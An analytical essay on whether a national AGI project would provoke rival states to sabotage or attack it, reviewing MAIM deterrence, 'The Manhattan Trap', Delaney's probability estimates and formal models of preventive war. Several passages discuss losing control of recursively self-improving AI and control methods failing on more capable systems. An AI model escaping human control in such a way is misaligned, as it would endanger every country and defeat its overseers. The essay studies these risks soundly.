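# Would a national AGI project provoke sabotage or attack by rival states?

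## What a national AGI project is and why it might alarm rivals

A national AGI project is a government-led programme that concentrates a country's chips, money and researchers on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Advocates and critics call it a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, recommended that the United States start one. Some strategists think a rival state would sabotage or attack such a project before it could succeed.

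The commission wanted Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), according to its opening letter. They marked ten of the report's 32 recommendations as the most important and listed this one first. As part of this recommendation, they asked Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked it to direct the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings that require American suppliers to fill defence orders ahead of other customers' orders.

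Both measures work through private firms. The commissioners wanted the US government to become a very large customer whose orders took priority, and to say openly that it was in a race. They did not ask for a state laboratory, a merger of the existing ones or secrecy. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about the plan the following February, neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate the AI industry much, so the programme would have put large amounts of public money into lightly regulated companies.

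What the money was to buy is less clear than it looks. In the chapter behind the recommendation, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are two targets. A system could equal a competent professional in every field and still lose to the best people in each. The second target comes close to superintelligence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The three are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. Other writers use the abbreviation ASI for the same thing.)

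The evidence in the chapter supports competing with China in AI generally. The commissioners found that, as of 2024, the United States led in most of the ingredients of AI. Chinese firms trailed by about five years in mass-producing leading-edge logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67 percent of the world cloud market, against roughly 8 percent for their three largest Chinese competitors. Industry insiders put Chinese generative models at least a year behind, although by June 2024 some analysts rated the best of them level with OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures. The commissioners also described China's efforts to catch up, including more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 and a government plan to be a leader in AI by 2030. They noted that 119 of the almost 2,000 contracts the Chinese armed forces awarded between April and November 2020 appeared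 to concern AI directly, most of them for autonomous vehicles and reconnaissance.

These findings describe a serious competitor, but not a Chinese sprint for AGI. The commissioners use the term "AGI" in their recommendation but not in their analysis of AI. Some of their findings point to a scattered industry rather than a crash programme. They counted about 50 Chinese companies developing models, and quoted the head of one of them, Baidu, complaining that so many models wasted computing power. If China was not racing for AGI in 2024, an American declaration that a race was on would have given it a reason to start.

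### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Five months before the commission reported, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much larger effort in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). According to Fortune (2025), the essay made him widely known almost overnight. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, after frightening demonstrations or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories change opinion in Washington. In his scenario, the leading laboratories merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

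He thinks outright nationalisation is possible but unlikely. Instead, the Pentagon might work with the merged laboratory much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the cloud providers, the AI companies and the government.

He calls his main claim descriptive, but he also argues for the project. He writes that a start-up cannot stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and that only a state can vet and monitor staff and guard buildings to the necessary standard. He also argues that a chief executive should not command what he considers the most powerful of weapons. Under his plan, close allies would join on the model of the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. If a wider group of countries, including non-democracies,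 gave up their own projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses, they would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence offensively against them.

Aschenbrenner nevertheless wrote that the data centres would need protection from "adversary sabotage, or outright attack", and that whoever ran the project would have to "fend off all-out attacks by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He is the best-known advocate of a national project, and its critics agree with him that it could be attacked, but the two sides disagree about whether that danger is a reason to guard the project or a reason not to start it.

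### What would set it apart from a private laboratory

Cost alone would not distinguish a national AGI project from corporate ones. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, or around $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares that figure with Stargate, the OpenAI-led data-centre venture, whose backers had committed roughly the same amount per year. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aiming at superintelligence are already under way.

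The larger change would be in who decides what the system is for. A company trains models to sell them, and its foreign competitors can often buy, rent or imitate what it makes. A government might keep selling them, but it would have defence and intelligence purposes from the start, and foreign military planners would have to assume that those purposes came first. Government direction matters more here than government ownership. Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory, for example, could keep private shareholders and still take orders from Washington.

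A national project would also concentrate AI development that the market spreads across several companies. Aschenbrenner wants the Western effort to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the processors developers use to train AI). When several companies are close behind one another, crippling one delays the field very little, but if they were merged, the same sabotage might set back the whole country. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the case for racing to superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the tighter and more centralised the project, the more damage a single military attack could do.

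Secrecy could also alarm rivals. Chinese developers have benefited a good deal from American openness. USCC describes them building on AI models that American firms had released for anyone to use, and reaching restricted Nvidia chips through rented cloud services. A classified project would shut off much of that access. It would also leave foreign governments guessing how far the work had gone, and they may well assume the worst.

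Rivals would have less doubt about the project's purpose. The commissioners used the word "racing". Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They observe that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry. A statement like this binds nobody when a private executive makes it, but it would become government policy if Congress wrote it into law.

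A project can have some of these features without the others. The commission's version has state money and a declared aim but leaves the companies separate. Aschenbrenner's combines central direction, pooled chips, secrecy and a strategic purpose. The Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, applies federal computing to scientific research. A rival could reasonably ignore one of these projects and be alarmed by another, so the claim that "a Manhattan Project" would provoke an attack is too vague to be useful unless its author specifies the kind of project.

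### What a nuclear-armed rival would fear

A rival's worst case is that the project produces a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every other state, including nuclear powers, and keep doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can coerce others but is still vulnerable to their nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman use the term "decisive military advantage" and argue that superintelligence would confer one only under two conditions. First, military capability has to increase very quickly, since a gradual increase would give others time to keep up or interfere. Second, the new capability has to defeat nuclear deterrence, which depends on a state's ability to retaliate after an attack. An AI system might do that by finding submarines, tracking mobile missile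 launchers, or making missile defence good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

Human-level AI might not do this. As Katzke and Futerman note, a country could benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which is slow and which other countries can copy. A project to build AGI should therefore alarm rivals less than a project to build superintelligence, unless they expect AGI to lead to superintelligence within a year or two, as Aschenbrenner does. The commission's two-part definition covers both human-level AI and superintelligence.

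A national AGI project would threaten strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman trace the idea to a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave priority to "highly survivable" forces, and they note that Chinese strategists have their own version, based on mutual vulnerability. If a government believed an American project would remove its ability to retaliate, it would see the project as a threat to its survival well before any system was finished. It might then judge a limited cyber or conventional strike to be the smaller risk, reasoning that Washington would not want a nuclear war over a data centre either. Katzke and Futerman allow that the rival might instead fail to notice what was happening, or might expect to win the race, though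 a race that close would leave no room for safety work.

Katzke and Futerman are open about their assumptions. They grant two premises held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would confer a decisive advantage and that governments are rational and well informed, and show where these lead. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who holds those premises, but it is not evidence that leaders in Beijing or Moscow hold them, and the prediction of an attack depends on what those leaders believe.

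An attack of this kind would be preventive, meaning that it would aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker thinks is imminent. Writers on AI often say "preemptive" when they mean preventive. Katzke and Futerman do so when they discuss strikes on data centres before superintelligence exists, while Hendrycks and colleagues use the correct word. The distinction matters for predicting an attack because a government that expects an imminent strike has to act at once. A government that fears being weak in three years has time to spy, bargain, threaten or build its own project, and it may prefer any of these to war.

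Sabotage is covert or deniable damage short of open military attack, such as malicious code that corrupts a training run (the long computation that produces a model), a bribed engineer, or a fire at a substation. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word more broadly to include missile strikes on data centres in describing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), their name for a condition in which rivals' sabotage stops or deters any state's bid for AI dominance. This broader usage groups together acts with very different risks, since a missile strike on American soil would be an act of war, while a ruined training run might never become public.

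### The comparison with a private race

Most of the reasoning so far applies to any laboratory that comes near superintelligence. A government that expects superintelligence to break its deterrent has reason to fear OpenAI or Google building it, especially since Washington could take over the system. Aschenbrenner thinks it would do so at once. A private race therefore already carries some risk of sabotage or attack, so the fear of superintelligence is not by itself an argument against a national project. It counts against one only if state direction, pooled chips, secrecy and a declared aim add to that risk. They might conceivably reduce it, since a guarded site is harder to sabotage and a government can make commitments to other governments that a company cannot.

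The question is whether a national project would make sabotage or attack more likely than a private race already does and, if so, whether the added risk outweighs the safety gained. Supporters claim that a single project would protect model weights from theft, end the commercial race that gives laboratories a reason to cut corners, and let the leader use part of its lead to make the system safe.

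The first of those gains is hard to separate from the danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that if foreign spies can get into the project, its adversaries may keep pace, shrinking the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work. But security good enough to protect the weights from spies could make an attack on the data centres more likely, because an adversary that is falling behind would lose its easiest way of catching up and have more reason to consider force.

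## The argument that a bid for monopoly invites sabotage

The best-known case for expecting an attack is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence alone endangers its rivals, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, and that the rivals can see the project and damage it. They conclude that the rivals will disable it before it succeeds, or threaten to. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a ruinous one in return. They think the great powers are already approaching a similar condition with AI.

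### Danger in success and in failure

Suppose an American project works and stays under American control. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of the original paper, expect a state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers to invent "superweapons", such as advanced missile defences or very destructive cyberweapons. They think any single weapon would matter less than how fast that state could produce the next one. Most military disadvantages are expensive but bearable, but a rival might not be able to bear facing a new weapon when it had only just learned to counter the last. Promises would not help much either, since an American assurance of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, to take their example.

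If the Americans lose control of the system, it threatens every country, including the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even American allies would have good reason to be alarmed.

Washington would find it hard to reassure Beijing about both an accident and a deliberate attack. Even if Beijing believed that Washington's intentions were peaceful, it would still have to fear an accident. Proof that the system was fully under control would also show that Washington had a weapon it could use against rivals. A rival can dismiss both dangers only if it doubts that superintelligence is coming or that it would be so powerful.

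Hendrycks and colleagues therefore need to explain how one country could get so far ahead. Their explanation is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and development. Each generation of AI builds a better one, so a lead of a few months could become enormous. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questioned whether this would happen, and he and his colleague Oscar Delaney pointed out that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite the AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about doing a decade of research in a year or a month, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot stake their security on these companies being wrong.

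This is a good argument for paying attention to the project, but a weaker one for attacking a nuclear power. A government that thinks a recursion is merely plausible has reason to spy on the project and prepare ways to disrupt it, because neither commits it to further action. It would need much more confidence to bomb a data centre.

The recursion also links the two dangers, because humans would supervise least when AI systems were designing their own successors. Katzke and Futerman reach the same link by starting from what a decisive advantage would require. A system would have to beat existing militaries, every other leading AI system, and any coalition of the two. They think this requires extremely rapid improvement. Control methods that work on one generation may then fail on a system many times more capable, with no time to devise new ones. Anyone who expects superintelligence to deliver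 a decisive advantage should therefore also expect a high risk of losing control of it.

### The ladder from espionage to war

The second premise is that rivals would have the opportunity to sabotage a project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that Hendrycks and Khoja say are too large and hot to move underground easily. They also describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. Critics dispute how much an outsider could learn about a project's progress, an objection raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

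Given the motive and the opportunity, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to escalate in stages. Rivals would first spy on the project to find out what it is doing. They would then sabotage it covertly, through insiders or hackers, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres and their power supply. Physical attacks on the sites would be a further step, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The most severe stage would be broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

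It is nearly safe to predict "sabotage" at the bottom of this ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, or military cyber commands to prepare attacks on data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. Both can be expected without any theory of superintelligence, so the discovery that Chinese hackers had penetrated an American laboratory would be weak evidence about whether Beijing would ever order a missile strike on one.

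### The compound in the desert

Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning against what they call the "Monopoly strategy", the plan to win a lasting monopoly on superintelligence through a single project. They picture a compound in the American desert, filled with the country's AI chips and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily detect it, and its stated purpose would be dominance. In their view, the plan assumes that China would wait quietly for either American orders or an American accident.

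If the project kept its Chinese researchers, Chinese intelligence would have many people to approach or pressure, but if the project dismissed them, it would lose some of the talent it needed to stay ahead.

The paper includes a tree of possible outcomes for such a project, which branches on whether rivals disable it, whether it outpaces China, whether it keeps control of recursive AI development, and whether it produces superintelligence or a superweapon. On one path, the Americans avoid sabotage, pull ahead and keep control, but never reach superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider extreme escalation the typical result of such a project and human extinction the worst. The tree shows how many things would have to go right, but it gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to judge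 how likely a good outcome is.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), continued to make the case in public that spring. CAIS's *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (2025) points to his warning in *The Economist* on 28 March. On a Lawfare podcast the same month, he said that racing ahead looked less robust than before because neither country could count on a substantial lead over the other. That reason does not depend on any sabotage or attack.

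The compound resembles Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory much more than it does the USCC commissioners' programme, which would declare a race but give China no single site to attack. The objection therefore applies fully to a project with one site and one purpose, but only partly to a government that buys a lot of AI from several firms.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman had made much the same prediction in December 2024, using the premises of those who favour racing to argue against it. If the United States must race because it could not tolerate a Chinese superintelligence, then China could not tolerate an American one either, and a government that expects to lose has to consider stopping its rival.

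Despite this symmetry, attacking the United States is riskier than racing it. Racing costs money, but an attack could bring about the destruction the rival was trying to avoid. Katzke and Futerman accept that a full nuclear exchange would be as bad for the rival as an American superintelligence, so their prediction depends on the rival believing it could keep the fighting limited. They note that Russian military planners have recently discussed limited nuclear strikes, and that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on its official promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They also think that having non-nuclear options makes a rival more likely to attack, since it could expect a milder response.

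The rival would also have to act before superintelligence arrived, because a decisive advantage would by definition leave China unable to deter the United States afterwards. Anyone who expects such an advantage therefore cannot reassure Beijing that its missiles will keep it safe.

Tight security does not solve this problem. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which the project loses its lead if spies get in and invites attack if it keeps them out. They think some espionage would succeed. The Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union, and a modern project would also be vulnerable to human error, bribery, extortion and ideology. Its scientists might also change their minds about whether anyone should build the system. Stricter isolation and surveillance would be expensive and might drive away the best scientists. If a theft succeeded, the United States could in effect be funding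 China's programme as well as its own.

This dilemma leaves out intermediate cases. Spies might learn enough to frighten their government without stealing enough to catch up, since a copied model is of limited use to a country that lacks the chips to run it at scale. The project could then suffer both a leak and an attack. But a rival that stole some of the work might also keep up well enough to believe it had alternatives to war.

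Katzke and Futerman allow three conditions under which a project might avoid a serious risk of attack, and they think each one fails:

- **The rival has not noticed what superintelligence would mean.** In that case it is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- **The United States hides how far it has got.** This would require concealing energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers from a major intelligence service. Katzke and Futerman consider it unlikely.
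- **The rival thinks it has a good enough chance of winning.** The race would then be too close to leave time for safety work.

The paper's answer to the condition about a rival that has not noticed works against someone who wants to race only because China is racing, but not against someone who wants American dominance for its own sake, or who thinks China will notice late and wants to finish before then. The list also omits a rival that understands the danger, knows how the project is going and expects to lose, but still holds back because it fears American retaliation or doubts that an attack would do enough damage. This omission matters because nuclear powers have behaved cautiously toward one another for decades.

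Katzke and Futerman reach a different conclusion than Hendrycks and colleagues do. They model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the other is restrained, and they recommend a treaty that would let each state verify that the other was not building superintelligence. Some supporters of such a treaty would enforce it with airstrikes on illegal data centres. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably be unnecessary, because fear of the conflict a race would bring might be enough to make both sides comply.

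### Delaney's three claims

The prediction of an attack is easier to assess in parts. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides it into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, but says Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

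He first claims that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. He gives this claim about a 70 percent chance of being true. China watches American AI closely, and American security is probably too weak to prevent this. A takeoff lasting months or years would give Beijing time to see what was happening. A much faster one might catch Beijing unawares, and a much slower one might never produce a decisive advantage, so an attack is likely only if AI improves at a speed in between.

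Two considerations keep the figure from being higher. First, doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States, so China could follow American progress accurately and still misjudge where it was heading. Second, nuclear deterrence may be hard to break. A country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal by exotic means would probably miss part of it, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation.

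Delaney next estimates a chance of about 60 percent that China, if it expected to be disempowered, would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. He lists cyberattacks, covert sabotage, assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear weapons, and thinks the likelihood drops steeply from the first to the last. Governments value their survival above nearly everything, and he finds it hard to see how Washington could bind itself before gaining an advantage that would free it from outside pressure. It might build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that it would restrict itself that much.

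He also sees reasons for China to hold back. Even with a decisive advantage, the United States might find that disempowering China was not worth it. China may fear escalation or believe it can catch up. It would also have trouble choosing when to act, since the United States could add computing power gradually, without ever doing anything that obviously called for a response. Attacks on another country's civilian AI industry, other than by hacking, are far outside normal international conduct, though they would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

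The last claim is that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. Delaney again puts the probability at about 60 percent. He expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and he thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, given its record of issuing "final warnings" and doing little to follow through, or they might find it humiliating to give in.

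Multiplying the three figures gives Delaney about 25 percent. He takes this as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. For the question of whether rivals would attack, however, the claim about American surrender is beside the point. His first two figures alone give 42 percent. Delaney does not set out the separate branches, but they follow from his numbers:

| Outcome | Probability |
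|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 30% |
| China expects it, but no attack causes a six-month delay | 28% |
| Attacks cause such a delay and the United States presses on | 17% |
| Attacks cause such a delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

The 17 percent branch is the most worrying, because in it two nuclear powers are fighting and neither has given way. The risk of attempted sabotage would be higher than 42 percent, since Delaney does not count attacks that fail or cause only a short delay.

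These numbers are one informed person's judgment, with no record of similar cases to support them. Delaney also does not compare a national project with a private race. He treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, while acknowledging that private companies currently make many of the decisions. A national project would probably raise his figure for the claim about Chinese fears, because an official bid for superintelligence is harder to dismiss as corporate talk. Its effect on the other two figures is less clear. The greater risk of retaliation for attacking a government site might discourage China. If China attacked anyway, a president would find it harder to abandon a national project than to let a company take the loss, but could also negotiate a halt, which a company could not do.

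### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

MAIM is meant to prevent a bid for dominance, preferably without any sabotage. Three analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, doubted this within days of the paper's appearance. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state's loss would be "essentially the same" whether it gave up its AI programme or a rival destroyed it, so it might as well try for dominance.

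The threat of sabotage deters a state that expects a large gain from winning only if sabotage is very likely to succeed. Let *V* be the expected gain from winning, *C* the cost of the attempt and *p* the chance that sabotage stops it. If losing the project is the only penalty, trying is worthwhile whenever (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *C*. If *V* is twenty times *C*, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter the attempt. The people most likely to start a national AGI project are those who value winning most, which makes them harder to deter.

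Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Its rivals could apply pressure in steps and make clear which activities would lead to more pressure. The racing state would then have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. If it pressed on anyway, other governments would know it was hostile and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting such a response would go through with its bid.

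This reply gives the racer more to lose, but it changes the theory. Hendrycks and Khoja answer critics who compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence by saying that it does not depend on retaliation, because rivals simply disable a threatening project when they see one. Their reply to Rehman and colleagues, however, relies on the prospect of something worse than disablement. Fear of war may restrain a racer that might gamble if it feared only sabotage, but this kind of deterrence carries the risk of war that MAIM was meant to reduce. Spending on protection slows the research but also makes sabotage less likely to succeed.

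The RAND analysts' other main worry is escalation. Rehman and colleagues fear that a government with poor intelligence could strike a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but deny that MAIM would be the cause. They think the danger comes from building superintelligence, and that states would be even more likely to panic if they could neither see into a rival's project nor negotiate over it. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models.

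The argument has merit, and it counts against a national project whatever one thinks of MAIM. But it does not fully answer the objection to MAIM, because a policy of preparing sabotage, announcing it and keeping data centres exposed to it could make an early strike easier to order.

The two sides also disagree about whether sabotage is legitimate. The RAND analysts call a threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the description fits the bid for total dominance, and that disrupting the bid is self-defence. They even say that pursuing such dominance could count as an act of war. Their case is strongest when a rival has announced that it wants dominance and is close to getting it. Before that, they are asking others to accept a preventive attack as self-defence because of what a machine might do once it is finished. They call the threat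 "imminent", but a training run that might lead to superintelligence in two years is not imminent in the way that an army massing on a border is.

Proponents of MAIM expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments built their policies around MAD after seeing what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For MAIM to work, governments would have to accept attacks on data centres before anyone had seen a superintelligence do anything.

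It is also uncertain whether a Chinese threat of sabotage would be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many analysts in the American security establishment already understand the stakes and that their Chinese counterparts are probably just as alert. This makes it likely that someone in Beijing has a plan, but it is weaker evidence that a Chinese leader would carry one out. Delaney gives an attack a 60 percent chance because he finds the logic strong but thinks that institutions may be unwilling to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not do.

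The threat also has to be tied to a specific act, called a red line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. Nobody can reach the forbidden result without crossing it, others can monitor it, and the threatening state can explain it clearly. That state also needs a credible capability and a credible will to act. The harm it threatens has to exceed the gain from going ahead, and the RAND analysts think MAIM fails this condition. The other side also has to respond to costs and benefits.

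Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the red line. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if it proved faster. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

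Vague threats can work, but by Hendrycks and Khoja's own account, most of the leading AI companies plan to cross this particular line. A private laboratory that automated its research would cross it just as surely as a government project would.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Much of the disagreement over MAIM comes from conflating the claim that rivals would sabotage a bid for superintelligence with the claim that governments should base their policy on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hold both. The passage on MAIM in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that rivals "would not stand idly by", then advises on what the United States must make clear to rivals with destabilising projects of their own.

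Either claim could be true without the other. China might be ready to attack an American project, but the threat of attack might be a terrible foundation for policy because it would lead to war. Or China might do nothing if left to itself, even though both countries would be safer if they could create a believable threat. Delaney calls the two claims "descriptive" and "normative" MAIM and shows that the second depends on judgments the first does not involve. Someone who thinks that nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may welcome Chinese pressure, even at some risk of fighting, while someone more afraid of nuclear war, or of a future that China helps to shape, may not welcome it.

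The policies also differ, and some are opposites. Delaney suggests that, to make MAIM work, the United States should put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what it is doing and have options short of missiles. A government that preferred to race would harden its data centres, spread its training over many sites and promise severe retaliation. A national AGI project with the strict security Aschenbrenner wants would be closer to racing, and by MAIM's logic it would become more dangerous to rival states.

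Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence would eventually lead to cooperation. They say that states will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the ability to disrupt one another's projects would give them one. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. This is plausible if both sides interpret small acts of sabotage as the signals they are meant to be. If one side mistakes them for the start of a war, the states will never agree to inspections.

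Two of the RAND critics have since offered alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take seriously the danger of a race in which each state expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They also rely on resilience, and would make the American AI industry better able to withstand disruption, whereas MAIM requires it to stay vulnerable.

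## What formal models say about attacking a rising rival

Delaney's estimate of a 60 percent chance of a Chinese attack is a judgment about how one government would behave. Political scientists have a more general theory of why a state would start a war it expects to be damaging, even when all sides are rational and well informed.

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to reach one because of a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future power, because nobody will be able to hold it to that promise later. Its declining rival may therefore prefer to fight now, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, to avoid the bad peace terms it would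 have to accept once it is weaker.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states are disputing something worth 100, of which 20 comes this year and 80 in later years. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today and would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 50 to it (0.6 × 100 − 10). By next year its chance of winning will have dropped to 20 percent. A war then would be worth only 6 (0.2 × 80 − 10), and the rising state will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rising state gives up everything in dispute this year, the declining state gets only 26 in total, 20 now and 6 later. It therefore attacks, even though both sides know all these numbers and would do better under a deal, because nobody can enforce the deal. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 55 percent, next year's settlement would be worth 34, and a generous offer this year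 could keep the peace.

The risk of war depends more on the size and speed of a shift in power than on whether a shift occurs. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately, including preventive and preemptive attacks. A decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence would be a very large shift. Washington could offer Beijing better terms on trade or Taiwan this year, but those terms would be worth little if a superintelligent system later let Washington take them back.

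In the example, power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy outgrows another, but a government chooses to start a national AGI project. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied such choices in *Known Unknowns* (2014), and found that when a rival can see an arms programme perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the programme and nobody fights. War becomes possible when the rival cannot see it. A state may then try to arm in secret, and a rival that suspects this may strike on weak evidence, sometimes hitting a state that was not arming. This gives some support to the idea behind MAIM, that a visible bid for dominance can be deterred. It also suggests that a classified project would be more dangerous than an open one, and that secrecy could endanger a country even if its project was far from succeeding.

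### When an attack would be worth it

A rival deciding whether to attack has to compare the loss it might avoid with the cost of attacking. In a simple version, it attacks when

*s* × *q* × *L* > *K* + *r* × *C*

- *q* is the rival's estimate of the chance that the project succeeds and its owner uses the result against the rival.
- *L* is the loss the rival would then suffer.
- *s* is the chance that an attack prevents this loss.
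- *K* is the direct cost of attacking.
- *r* is the chance that the attack escalates into a wider war, and *C* is the cost of that war.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *L* is 100, *K* is 1, *r* is 0.2 and *C* is 80. Attacking then has an expected cost of 17.

| Situation | *q* | *s* | Expected gain | Expected cost | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 17 | Holds back |
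| After an official announcement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 17 | Attacks |
| After the project hardens its sites | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | 17 | Holds back |

The American AI systems can be the same in the top two rows. The announcement leads the rival to attack by changing its beliefs about where the work is heading and what Washington wants it for. With these numbers, the threshold for attacking is a *q* of 0.34, so a small change in belief would be enough.

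Escalation accounts for 16 of the 17 points of cost. An attack on a government site might be more likely to bring retaliation than an attack on a company. If the national project raised *r* from 0.2 to anything above 0.3, the cost would exceed 25 and the rival would hold back despite the announcement. A national project probably raises both *q* and *r* compared with a private race. Which effect is larger depends on the rival's beliefs, which the inequality does not determine.

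Covert sabotage can be worthwhile when a missile strike is not. If sabotage has a 10 percent chance of preventing the loss and a 2 percent chance of escalating, its expected cost is 2.6. Its expected gain before the announcement is 3, which leaves a net benefit of 0.4. After the announcement, the net benefit of sabotage would rise to 2.4, but that of a strike would be 8. The announcement could therefore lead a rival that was already sabotaging private laboratories to prefer bombing a data centre.

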